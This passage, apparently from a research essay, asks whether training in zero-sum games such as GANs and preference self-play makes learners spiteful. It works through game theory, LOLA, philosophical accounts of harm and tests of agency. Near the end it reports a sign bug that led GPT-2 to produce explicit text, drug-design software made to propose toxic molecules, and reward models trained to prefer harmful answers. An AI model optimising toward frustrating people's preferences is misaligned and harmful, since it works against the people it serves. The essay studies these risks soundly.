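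Two-player zero-sum games are an exception to the 2003 negative result, because some uncoupled processes always reach equilibrium in them. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that restricting attention to such games already provides information, since a player who knows the game is zero-sum can find the opponent's payoff function by changing the sign of its own. A training method may not use this information, which can be checked by changing the opponent's payoff and keeping everything else the same.

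### Matching pennies with a rival or a partner

In matching pennies, player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, and player 1's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Its slope with respect to p is 2(2q − 1). If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.7, the slope is 0.8, so player 1's next update makes heads more likely.

Player 2's payoff doesn't enter this calculation. The slope is 0.8 whether player 2 is a rival who wins whatever player 1 loses, as in the usual game, or a partner who gets the same payoff as player 1, so that both win when the coins match.

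The two games differ in what player 2 does next. Suppose p starts at 0.6 and both players update at the same time, each moving by 0.1 times its own slope.

| Updates so far | q with a rival | Player 1's slope with a rival | q with a partner | Player 1's slope with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
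| 3 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.92 | 1.69 |

Player 1's first update is identical in the two games. Later updates differ because a rival moves away from heads while a partner moves toward it. If player 2 were only a recording of the rival's moves, with no payoff, player 1 would learn exactly as it does against the rival.

Even a complete record of player 2's moves can show at most that the two players are opposed, not that their payoffs sum to zero. Suppose player 2 loses two pennies for every penny player 1 wins, and wins two for every penny player 1 loses. This game is not zero-sum, but if player 2 also takes steps half as large as in the zero-sum game, it makes the same moves.

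### One donation game, three sets of payoffs

In some games, the zero-sum form makes no difference even to the opponent's behavior. Two games are strategically equivalent if every player has the same best replies in both, even if the payoffs differ. One way to produce an equivalent game is to add a term to a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's choice. The term shifts the payoff of each of the player's options equally, so the best option stays the best. It also leaves the player's gradient unchanged, because it doesn't vary with the player's own choice. In Nash-style preference learning, the penalty on the rival's policy is such a term. It makes the payoffs sum to a constant without affecting training.

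Hwang and Rey-Bellet's *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2018) uses a stricter definition of equivalence, which requires the payoff difference between any two of a player's options to be the same in both games. Games equivalent in this sense also give a gradient learner the same slopes.

In the donation game, each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3. Let x₁ be 1 if player 1 donates and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ in the same way for player 2. The payoffs are

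player 1: −x₁ + 3x₂
player 2: −x₂ + 3x₁

Subtracting 2x₂ from player 1's payoff and 2x₁ from player 2's gives −x₁ + x₂ and −x₂ + x₁, which sum to zero. Subtracting 4x₂ and 4x₁ instead gives both players the same payoff, −x₁ − x₂, so their interests coincide. The table lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| | Donation game | Zero-sum version | Common-interest version |
|---|---|---|---|
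| Both donate | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 donates | −1, 3 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Only player 2 donates | 3, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Neither donates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, donating lowers the donor's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. The slope of each player's expected payoff with respect to its probability of donating is therefore always −1, so two gradient learners with the same starting point stop donating at the same rate in every game. This leaves them with 0 each in the donation game, where they could have had 2 each, but gives both the best possible result in the common-interest version.

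When training uses the true gradient, a learner gets exactly the same updates in the zero-sum version as in the common-interest version, so if training on the first made it spiteful, training on the second would too. If training instead estimates the gradient from sampled rewards, the extra terms change how noisy the updates are but not their average.

The equivalence depends on playing the game only once. Suppose instead that the game repeats, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the opponent donates first and then copies the player's previous move. In the donation game, always donating earns a total of 20 and never donating earns 3. In the zero-sum version, the totals are 0 and 1, so never donating is better. A term that depends only on the opponent's choice now matters, because the player's earlier moves influence that choice. The learner is still uncoupled, since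 the difference comes from its own payoff.

### How much of a game is zero-sum?

Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that any game splits in exactly one way into a zero-sum part, a common-interest part and a part that is strategically equivalent to both kinds of game. They normalize the first two parts so that each player's payoffs average zero over its own options, whatever the others choose. In a two-player game, each player's payoff in the third part depends only on its own choice, apart from terms that don't affect the gradient.

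For games with two options per player, their condition for equivalence to a zero-sum game is that the two players' combined payoffs add up to the same total on both diagonals of the payoff table. In the donation game, the combined payoffs are 4 and 0 on one diagonal and 2 and 2 on the other. Both diagonals total 4, so the game meets the condition. The test for equivalence to a common-interest game uses the difference between the players' payoffs instead of the sum. The donation game passes this test too, with 0 and 0 on one diagonal and −4 and 4 on the other. Matching pennies fails it, with 2 and 2 on one diagonal and −2 and −2 on the other. Matching pennies consists entirely of a normalized zero-sum part, so rewriting its payoffs in an equivalent form cannot remove the conflict.

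Player 1's payoffs alone don't determine how much conflict a game contains. Let M be player 1's payoffs in matching pennies, and let player 2's payoffs be aM for any number a. The zero-sum part of the game is then (1 − a)/2 times matching pennies, and the common-interest part is (1 + a)/2 times the version in which both players receive M. The game is all conflict at a = −1 and has none at a = 1. At a = 0, where player 2 has nothing at stake, the two parts are equal. Player 1's payoffs are M in every case, so its gradient carries no information about a.

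The size of each part also depends on the units of payoff. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues point out in *Decomposition of Games* (2020) that doubling one player's payoffs in matching pennies changes the decomposition but not the equilibrium. The doubled game has a zero-sum part 1.5 times the size of matching pennies and a common-interest part 0.5 times the size of matching pennies. Doubling a gradient learner's payoffs has the same effect as doubling its step size.

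### What a GAN's generator receives

A GAN seems to be a hard case for this argument because, in the original game, the generator's payoff is defined as the discriminator's loss. Training the generator therefore uses the discriminator's payoff with a minus sign.

But the generator's update uses that function only as the generator's loss, with the discriminator's weights held fixed. The generator receives only noise as input, not the value of the game, the discriminator's scores for real pictures, or any information about how the discriminator will change.

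As in matching pennies, we can check this by changing the opponent's payoff. If we keep the generator's loss and the discriminator's current weights, but make the discriminator's next update raise the scores of fakes instead of lowering them, the generator's current update stays the same. The discriminator's objective affects the generator only later, through the discriminator's updated weights. A GAN trained with ordinary gradient steps is therefore uncoupled, even though both payoffs come from one formula.

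The same holds for the classifier in adversarial training, which receives altered pictures and their correct labels, and for a model trained by the usual preference-learning methods, which is updated according to how often a judge prefers its answers. In each case, the zero-sum form affects the learner only through what the other player produces, such as harder pictures or better rival answers.

This is evidence against the sufficiency thesis no matter how simple the networks are, because a far more capable generator would still not have the discriminator's payoff in its update rule.

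### What the network can infer

However, "uncoupled" describes the learning rule, not the trained network. A network's input may include the opponent's moves, the position on a chessboard, or a statement that it is competing. The network may then be able to estimate what its opponent is trying to do, and training will favor such an estimate if it leads to better moves. For example, a chess program that predicts replies has to take some account of which moves are good for the other side.

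Macé and colleagues argue that harming others is a direct proxy for reward in zero-sum games. Uncoupled learning adds a step to this argument, because the learner never receives the other players' rewards. Before "make the other side do worse" can guide its behavior, the network must learn to recognize when the other side is doing worse. A chess learner could do this from the board, where a lost queen is visible, but a GAN's generator has no input that would let it do anything similar.

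Playing against an opponent may also give a learner less information than it seems to. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained some of their agents on batches of episodes, keeping both policies fixed during each episode and updating them only between episodes. In matching pennies, the difference between a rival and a partner is how player 2 changes in response to player 1. With this training, those changes happen between episodes, when the policy receives no input.

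At equilibrium, a learner may be unable to tell whether its game is zero-sum. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that choosing every option equally often is an equilibrium in both normalized zero-sum and normalized common-interest games. A rival and a partner may therefore both show heads half the time, although two partners who learn by gradient steps will leave this equilibrium after any small disturbance.

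### Learning rules that use the opponent's payoff

Some methods deliberately break the uncoupled condition. Foerster and colleagues designed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which an agent takes into account how its own choices will affect the opponent's next update. They call an agent that follows only its own gradient a naive learner. A LOLA agent adds a correction to that gradient, which is the product of two quantities:

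- how much the agent's payoff changes when the opponent's strategy changes;
- how much the agent's own strategy changes the opponent's next learning step.

The opponent's learning step follows the slope of the opponent's payoff, so the correction changes sign when that payoff does.

In a single round of matching pennies with p = 0.6, q = 0.7 and a step size of 0.1 for player 2, the first quantity is 2(2p − 1) = 0.4. The second is −0.4 with a rival and 0.4 with a partner. The correction is therefore −0.16 with a rival, which lowers player 1's slope from 0.80 to 0.64, and 0.16 with a partner, which raises it to 0.96. The naive learner reached the same two slopes in the earlier table, but only after player 2 had moved.

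In competitive gradient descent, the optimizer that stabilized some GANs, each player's step contains the gradient of the other player's loss. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, interpret this step as the result of a chain of expectations. If each player assumes that the other will stay put, the result is ordinary gradient descent. If each assumes that the other assumes this, the result has the same form as LOLA's correction. Continuing the chain without end gives competitive gradient descent. The table applies all three rules to the same starting point, with a step size of 0.1.

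| Learning rule | Player 1's effective slope with a rival | With a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LOLA | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Competitive gradient descent | 0.55 | 1.14 |

LOLA also responds to terms that a naive learner ignores. Suppose player 1 gets an extra penny whenever player 2 shows heads. This doesn't change player 1's best reply or its own gradient. But the first of the two quantities rises from 0.4 to 1.4, and with a rival, player 1's slope falls from 0.64 to 0.24. The rival wants the coins to differ, so player 1 can give it a reason to show heads more often by showing heads less often. LOLA agents can therefore behave differently in two strategically equivalent games.

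Learning rules that use the opponent's payoff, such as LOLA, can reach an equilibrium that naive learners miss, at least in small games. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on endlessly repeated matching pennies, with access to exact gradients. Naive learners ended at the equilibrium in none of 50 runs. LOLA agents chose the equilibrium strategy 98.8 percent of the time, and their average rewards varied far less between runs. Foerster and colleagues suggest that LOLA agents anticipate that exploiting an opponent's mistake would make them easier to exploit at the next update.

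They also trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, and naive learners 20.8 percent. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The average reward per round was −1.06 for LOLA agents and −1.98 for naive learners, where −1 means both players always cooperate and −2 means both always defect. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner's score was still better than the −1.98 that naive learners averaged against each other.

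In these experiments, information about the opponent's payoff made agents more stable in the zero-sum game and more cooperative in the mixed one. The agents in both games are too simple to be spiteful. Each consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The opponent's payoff influenced these probabilities, but no part of the agent could represent that payoff.

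According to *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, a LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, and this is false when two LOLA agents meet. Both then act as if they could shape the other's learning without having to adapt in return, and they can move away from a stable equilibrium. This flaw limits what we can infer from LOLA about stronger learners. *LOQA* (2024) describes several other successors to LOLA that try to fix such faults.

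### Critics with access to the other players

Many reinforcement learning systems train two networks for each agent. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training then makes actions with high estimates more likely. When several agents learn together, developers often give the critics extra information that the actors lack.

The best-known example is MADDPG, which *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced for cooperative, competitive and mixed tasks. During training, each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. Including the other agents' actions makes the effects of an agent's own action more predictable, which makes learning easier. After training, only the actors remain, and each uses only its own observations.

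MADDPG's central critics do not detect that a game is zero-sum, because each learns to predict only its own agent's reward, even though the stored data include every agent's rewards. MADDPG therefore remains uncoupled, meaning that an agent's updates depend on the other agents' actions but not their rewards. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) argues that the MADDPG paper does not distinguish clearly enough between using a central critic and explicitly modeling other agents' policies.

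If a critic instead learned from all players' rewards, the effect would depend on how it combined them. If it predicted only their sum, it would have nothing to learn in a zero-sum game, because the sum is always zero. If it estimated each player's rewards separately, training could use those estimates to predict how opponents will act. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) describes an agent that estimates the value of every combination of actions and updates on the assumption that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium. The agent must estimate its opponent's payoffs as well as its own, because an equilibrium depends on both.

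LOLA also needs the opponent's rewards when it works from samples. Foerster and colleagues tested a version in which agents had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behavior, but the correction still contained the opponent's reward. In the test game, two agents collected colored coins, and each agent lost 2 points when the other took a coin of its color. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own color about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for agents that had to estimate the opponent's policy.

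### When others can observe a preference

Even if a learner never receives the opponent's payoff, training can favor spite as a commitment device, as long as others can observe the preference. Suppose one player offers another either 5 or 2 out of 10, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. A player who cares only about money accepts 2, but a vengeful player refuses it. If the first player can tell them apart, it offers 2 to the one who would accept and 5 to the vengeful one, so the vengeful player earns more. If the first player can't tell them apart and offers everyone 2, the vengeful player gets nothing.

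Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this effect in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, people act on their own preferences, but evolution selects them by a separate payoff, their fitness. When people can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning no other strategy would give everyone higher fitness if everyone adopted it. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with fitness as the payoff.

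In all three versions of the donation game, the only outcome that can be stable when preferences are hidden is that nobody donates. When preferences are visible, this is still true of the common-interest version, but only mutual donation can be stable in the original game. In the zero-sum version, any behavior that everyone shares gives everyone a fitness of zero, so the efficiency condition rules nothing out. Games that are identical for an uncoupled gradient learner can therefore select for different preferences once others can observe those preferences.

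But this route to spite is weak in zero-sum games. If the opponent in a two-player zero-sum game uses its minimax strategy, the other player can't get more than the value of the game, whatever its preferences are. Being visibly willing to hurt oneself to hurt the opponent works as a threat only if both sides can lose at once, and in a zero-sum game one side's loss is the other's gain. Macé and colleagues likewise expect commitment to favor spite in games such as Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

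## Could any part of these systems be harmed, or want to harm?

The counterexample argument relies on the claim that the components of GANs, adversarial training and Nash-style preference learning show no spite. This could be true because nothing in these systems can be harmed, or because nothing in them can want to harm. Either explanation could hold without the other. A falling boulder can injure someone without wanting anything, and a man who shoots at a scarecrow because he mistakes it for his neighbor wants to harm someone but doesn't.

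The scarecrow case matters more for zero-sum training because a learner might come to want to harm others by practicing on something that can't be harmed. The lack of a victim therefore doesn't show that such training is safe. The counterexample argument depends on nothing in the system wanting to do harm.

### What it takes to be harmed

Counterfactual accounts of harm are dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which presents a critical paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh. On these accounts, an event harms you only if you would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) defends a precise version, on which an event is harmful overall for a subject if and only if the subject is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. The closest world is the one most similar to ours.

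On this account, harm doesn't require ill will. Hanna agrees with another philosopher, Ben Bradley, that a boulder harms a person in the same way whether it fell or someone pushed it. The pusher's intentions affect only how much blame the pusher deserves.

The account also counts some lost benefits as harms. In one of Bradley's examples, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Bradley thinks Batman merely fails to benefit Robin. Hanna replies that if Batman would otherwise have handed the clubs over, his change of mind does harm Robin slightly.

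Even so, only something that can be better or worse off can be harmed. Hanna accepts that the account may need a separate theory of well-being to answer some questions about harm. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the account only appears to be neutral between such theories.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in a passage reproduced in *Joel Feinberg (1926-2004) on Animal Rights* (2008), says that many higher animals have appetites, urges and rudimentary purposes, and that their welfare consists in the integrated satisfaction of these. On this view, harming such an animal means frustrating what it wants. On other accounts, an event harms someone by putting them in a bad state, such as pain, regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

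In the GAN example with two outcomes, the best discriminator's loss rises from 1.285 to 1.386 as the generator comes to match the data. The loss would have stayed lower if the generator hadn't improved, but the discriminator is worse off only if a low loss is good for it.

We have reason to doubt that the discriminator's loss measures its welfare. Suppose a developer adds a term to the loss that depends only on the generator and falls by 0.202 over the same period. The total loss now falls by 0.101 instead of rising by 0.101. As in the donation game, the added term doesn't affect training, so the discriminator ends up with the same weights and scores. If loss measured welfare, the generator would harm the discriminator under the original formula and benefit it under the new one, although the discriminator is the same in both cases. A person's welfare can also depend on things outside their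 control, but we could decide which description is right by looking at what the person wants, whereas for the discriminator we have only the formula.

The perturbed input, such as a picture, is an array of numbers, and the search alters a copy of it. An array has no appetites and feels no pain. Feinberg makes a similar point about rocks in *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations*. He considers a rock the wrong kind of thing to have rights, though we may still have reasons to treat it carefully. Likewise, altering a road sign so that a car misreads it may hurt the passengers, but it doesn't harm the sign.

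Training makes a rejected answer less likely to appear, which looks a little like Robin missing out on golf clubs he would have enjoyed. But a text gains nothing when someone reads it. A reader who would have liked the rejected answer might be slightly worse off without it, and on Hanna's view this can be a small harm. However, the reader's loss is not any player's payoff, and ordinary score-based training could cause it too.

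A language model is a less clear case than a discriminator or a picture, because it is harder to rule out that it has preferences. Even if it does, self-play gives no particular reason to think that losing comparisons frustrates them, because the same model writes both the winning and the losing answer.

### Three tests of agency

A spiteful system must at least have goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whether a system has them. The three below weren't designed for GANs, perturbation searches or preference-trained language models, so applying them here takes some extrapolation.

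#### Predicting a system by its goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a way of predicting behavior. You treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that an object really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behavior.

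The method has to predict something we didn't already know. We could say that a lectern wants to stay at the center of the civilized world and believes it is there now. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that anyway.

A thermostat is a marginal case. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism with a different sensor and output could control the water level in a tank. Dennett concludes that the thermostat's connection to the world is too limited for its states to be about heat or boilers in any rich sense. That would change if it had many ways of learning about the room and acting on it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, similarly emphasizes unity. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and the goal of finding food connects behaviors that a physiological description would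 leave separate.

Saying that a trained generator "wants to fool the discriminator" lets us predict that its pictures will look real, which we already expect because it was trained to make realistic ones. The perturbation search resembles the thermostat. With a different loss function, the same code would search for changes that make a classifier more accurate or make a picture look more like a cat.

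Language models differ from these systems in that *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining their behavior. For example, if the prompt mentions that the reader is a child, we can predict that the model will use simpler words by assuming it is trying to be understood. Nobody could work this out from the weights by hand.

When we take Dennett's intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. He thinks bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation. In preference training, "it wants to give a good answer" predicts the model's behavior as well as "it wants the other answer to lose", so the intentional stance gives no reason to call the model spiteful.

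Passing this test may also show less than Dennett claims in *True Believers*. In his earlier writing, which Stephen Stich discusses in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a computer can count as an intentional system whether or not it really has beliefs and desires.

#### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by its responses to inputs, such as "turn right at a wall", and an agent by its goal, such as "reach the red balloon". If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, then

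probability that the system is an agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all agent descriptions, and M_d is the same average over the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation overwhelmingly favored a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the calculation favored an agent by about 940 to 1. The calculation also favored a device when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, although someone might describe that triangle as wanting to avoid walls.

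Outside such small examples, a description's length matters because simpler descriptions can start with a higher probability. A thermostat's rule and its goal are about equally short, so it could be either a device or an agent. Orseau and colleagues contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but describing its reactions requires a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is a short description.

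The perturbation search is again like the thermostat, since the description of its mechanism, "move each pixel in the direction that raises the loss", is about as short as the description of its goal, "raise the loss". A language model is more like AlphaGo's network, since describing it by its weights would take a very long time, while "give answers that people prefer" is short and predicts a good deal of its behavior.

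A generator is harder to classify. It also has many weights and a simple goal, such as producing realistic images of bedrooms. But the goal doesn't predict which bedroom it will produce from a given list of random numbers, while the weights predict every pixel. The classification depends on how much detail we want to predict and how heavily we penalize long descriptions.

In a zero-sum game, a player who wants to win and one who wants the other player to lose would choose the same moves. Observing a player's moves, however long the game lasts, therefore doesn't change the relative odds of the two goals.

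#### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test based only on actual behavior can lead us to mistake luck for purpose. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently.

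In their example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters swap the probabilities for the cheese and let the mouse learn about the change, it will start going left. The mouse is therefore an agent.

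A second experiment tests whether the mouse values its position as an end or as a means. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. A test for spite has to make the same distinction, because spite is a terminal preference.

Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with its creation process. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the weights no longer change after training.

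A trained generator therefore fails the test by itself, but passes if we count its training procedure as part of the system, because that procedure would have produced a different generator if the discriminator had scored pictures differently. The perturbation search passes without any training, because it computes different alterations as soon as we give it a new classifier.

A language model's weights are fixed too, but we can tell the model about a change, as we can tell a person. If we state in the prompt that the judge now prefers short answers, the model may write shorter ones. It passes to the extent that it uses such information.

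| | Dennett | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | Goals add little | Unclear | Not an agent |
| Generator with its training procedure | Goals add something | Unclear | Agent |
| Perturbation search | Marginal, like a thermostat | Marginal, like a thermostat | Agent |
| Preference-trained language model | Goals predict a lot | Probably an agent | Agent if it adapts to the prompt |

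The tests give the most conflicting results for the search, which is a few lines of code. It adapts better than a trained generator when the effects of its actions change, but it has no representation of what anyone wants. Spite requires both such a representation and a goal, and only the language model could plausibly have both.

Kenton and colleagues' full procedure, which uses experiments to infer which agents a system contains, also has trouble with zero-sum games. It correctly identifies two agents in an actor-critic system, because the actor and the critic optimize different quantities. But if a human and a robot share one goal, it wrongly identifies them as a single agent. It would presumably make the same error with a GAN's two networks if V were a single variable in the model, even though one network raises V and the other lowers it.

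In a zero-sum game, one player's payoff determines the other's, so using a separate variable for each network's payoff would conflict with the advice that variables should be logically independent. To test whether a player values its rival's loss for its own sake, experimenters first have to break the link between the payoffs. A modified version of matching pennies does this by letting one player choose whether the other loses a penny.

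### How much a harmless generator proves

These results support the strongest objection to the counterexample argument. A generator that can't have spiteful preferences will show no spite whether or not zero-sum training makes more capable learners spiteful, so its lack of spite is not evidence about those learners.

The absence of spite in a generator that can't represent others' preferences is no evidence for or against the capable-learner thesis, which is only about learners that can. Under Bayes' rule, we update on evidence by multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Such a generator shows no spite with probability 1 whether the thesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who gave the thesis a 20 percent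 chance before looking at any such generators should still give it 20 percent after looking at a million.

The evidence against the sufficiency thesis is much stronger, because a single generator without spite refutes it. If we allow a 1 percent chance that the generator is spiteful and researchers have failed to notice, the likelihood ratio is 0.01. This lowers an initial 20 percent probability that the thesis is true to about a quarter of one percent (the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0025).

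A defender could say that the sufficiency thesis was never meant to cover systems this simple, but this replaces it with the capable-learner thesis and concedes that a minus sign in the objective is not enough by itself. The objection therefore limits the counterexample argument without overturning it.

Good behavior by a language model during preference training also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because that training offers no harming action.

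A model's behavior is useful evidence of spite when spiteful and ordinary models would behave differently. Suppose we could give a model chances to hurt a rival without penalty, and that a spiteful model would take 30 percent of them and an ordinary model 1 percent. If the model took none of ten independent chances, the likelihood ratio for spite would be (0.7/0.99)¹⁰, or about 0.03. This would lower a 20 percent prior probability that the model is spiteful to about 0.8 percent.

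### Defining spite by behavior

One could reply that the objection requires too much of a spiteful system. We could define a disposition to harm by behavior alone, as a tendency to take harmful actions that don't benefit the actor, across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. This definition requires no inner representation, so we could no longer dismiss a generator as too simple to have such a disposition. Dennett's view supports this kind of definition, because he holds that whether a system has a desire depends on how well attributing that desire to it predicts its behavior.

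The definition of wanting to harm has to cover what a system would do if circumstances changed. Otherwise, a slope where rocks keep falling on hikers might meet it. A natural test is to train a generator, fix its weights and pair it with a new discriminator.

Suppose the generator has learned to produce A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, as in its training data. The new discriminator has real data with the opposite proportions and has learned to score A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, the best scores against this generator. Its loss is 1.001. If the generator switched to producing only B, that loss would rise to 2.110. A generator with a general tendency to raise discriminators' losses would make the switch.

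The trained generator keeps producing A 80 percent of the time. It receives only random numbers, so it can't respond to a different discriminator. It is disposed to produce certain outputs, and their effect on a discriminator's loss depends on the discriminator.

This second argument against the sufficiency thesis doesn't depend on what the generator can represent. But the generator is still not evidence for or against the capable-learner thesis (the likelihood ratio is still 1), because it lacks the necessary input and the result would be the same whether or not zero-sum training makes learners with that input spiteful.

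The result changes if training continues, because the updates now push the generator toward B. The generator and its training procedure together do tend to raise the loss of whatever discriminator the generator faces. If we called this tendency spite, all zero-sum training would be spiteful by definition, since the minus sign in the code would be enough to qualify. We would still have to answer the original question of whether a system keeps the tendency when the training procedure is no longer running.

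In a zero-sum GAN, the generator gains when the discriminator's loss rises, so raising that loss also fails the requirement that the action bring the actor no gain. The non-saturating loss allows a cleaner test because the discriminator's loss can change while the generator's payoff stays about the same. For two fakes, discriminator scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give the generator about the same average payoff as scores of 0.3 and 0.83, but the discriminator's average loss on the fakes is 0.69 in the first case and about 1.07 in the second. The generator's payoff doesn't favor the second pair, so a consistent preference for such pairs would need another explanation, though not necessarily spite.

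A behavioral definition also leaves out part of what worries Macé and colleagues. They focus on preferences because agents generally work to preserve them, so preferences are more likely to last than other aspects of behavior. A record of harmful actions doesn't show whether the system would resist losing the tendency behind them. It also doesn't always distinguish spite from justified punishment, since developers may want an agent to punish uncooperative behavior. Macé and colleagues say that good tests don't exist yet, and suggest examining an agent's reasons for punishing as well as the punishments.

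## When does the sign of an objective lead to harmful behavior?

In GANs, adversarial training and Nash-style preference learning, no component can take a harmful action, so these methods can't show what a minus sign does where harm is possible. Some other systems can cause harm. Reversing one sign made a text generator produce offensive text and a drug-design program propose poisons. In a simple video game, agents attacked each other although their rewards contained no minus sign.

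### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as a cheerful one. People picked the best of four continuations of each passage. As usual in RLHF, a reward model learned from these choices to give each continuation a score, r, and training adjusted the language model to increase

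R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage, y the continuation, π the model in training and ρ the original model. On average, the second term is the same kind of KL penalty as in the preference game, with strength β. The raters judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A change to the code then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their description makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole of R, which would have rewarded the model for departing from normal language, and the second reversal undid this for the penalty. The model was then maximizing

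−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

which favors fluent text with the lowest possible score. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota's workers can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

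The table uses made-up numbers, with β = 0.5, to show how rare content can come to dominate a policy's output. The policy that maximizes R gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ e^(r/β). With the bug, this becomes ρ e^(−r/β).

| Continuation | Score r | Original model | Correct sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 50% | 98.2% | under 0.01% |
| Gloomy | −1 | 49% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
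| Explicit | −6 | 1% | under 0.01% | 99.8% |

The result was so bad because r represented human approval. If r had measured the length of the text, the same bug would have produced short continuations instead of long ones, which would have done little harm. The minus sign in a GAN applies to the discriminator's payoff, which doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

We could describe the faulty run as a zero-sum game in which the raters' payoff was r and the model's, apart from the penalty, was the negative of r. The model's outer objective was then to frustrate people's preferences, which is close to how Macé and colleagues define spite. But they apply the term to the inner objective, and nothing in the incident indicates that the model had any preference about the raters. Correct code and raters with the opposite tastes would have produced the same training signal, and a model that had only learned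 to write explicit text would have behaved the same way.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison that changed what the score measured but kept the training procedure. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance to prefer the harmful answers. The models then came to prefer harmful answers to general questions too. Control models, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, did not develop this general preference. Both groups learned by raising the score of the preferred answer above the other's, so the difference came from the content of the answers.

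### A toxicity score in reverse

The second reversal was deliberate. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an experiment that a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, ran for a talk on misuse at an arms control conference. The company's software for designing medicines normally penalized toxicity, but for the experiment the company made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, the software had proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent, though nobody made any of them.

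In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) reported the result as a warning to their field. According to King's College London, they had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never considered the possibility of misuse. They recommended controls on access to such models and a hotline for reporting misuse.

As with the text generator, there was no opponent, and the score whose sign was reversed estimated something that matters to people. The software can search for high toxicity scores in the same way as low ones, without any concept of a victim. A person chose the goal, and someone would still have to make the substance before it could hurt anyone.

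### Attacks without a minus sign

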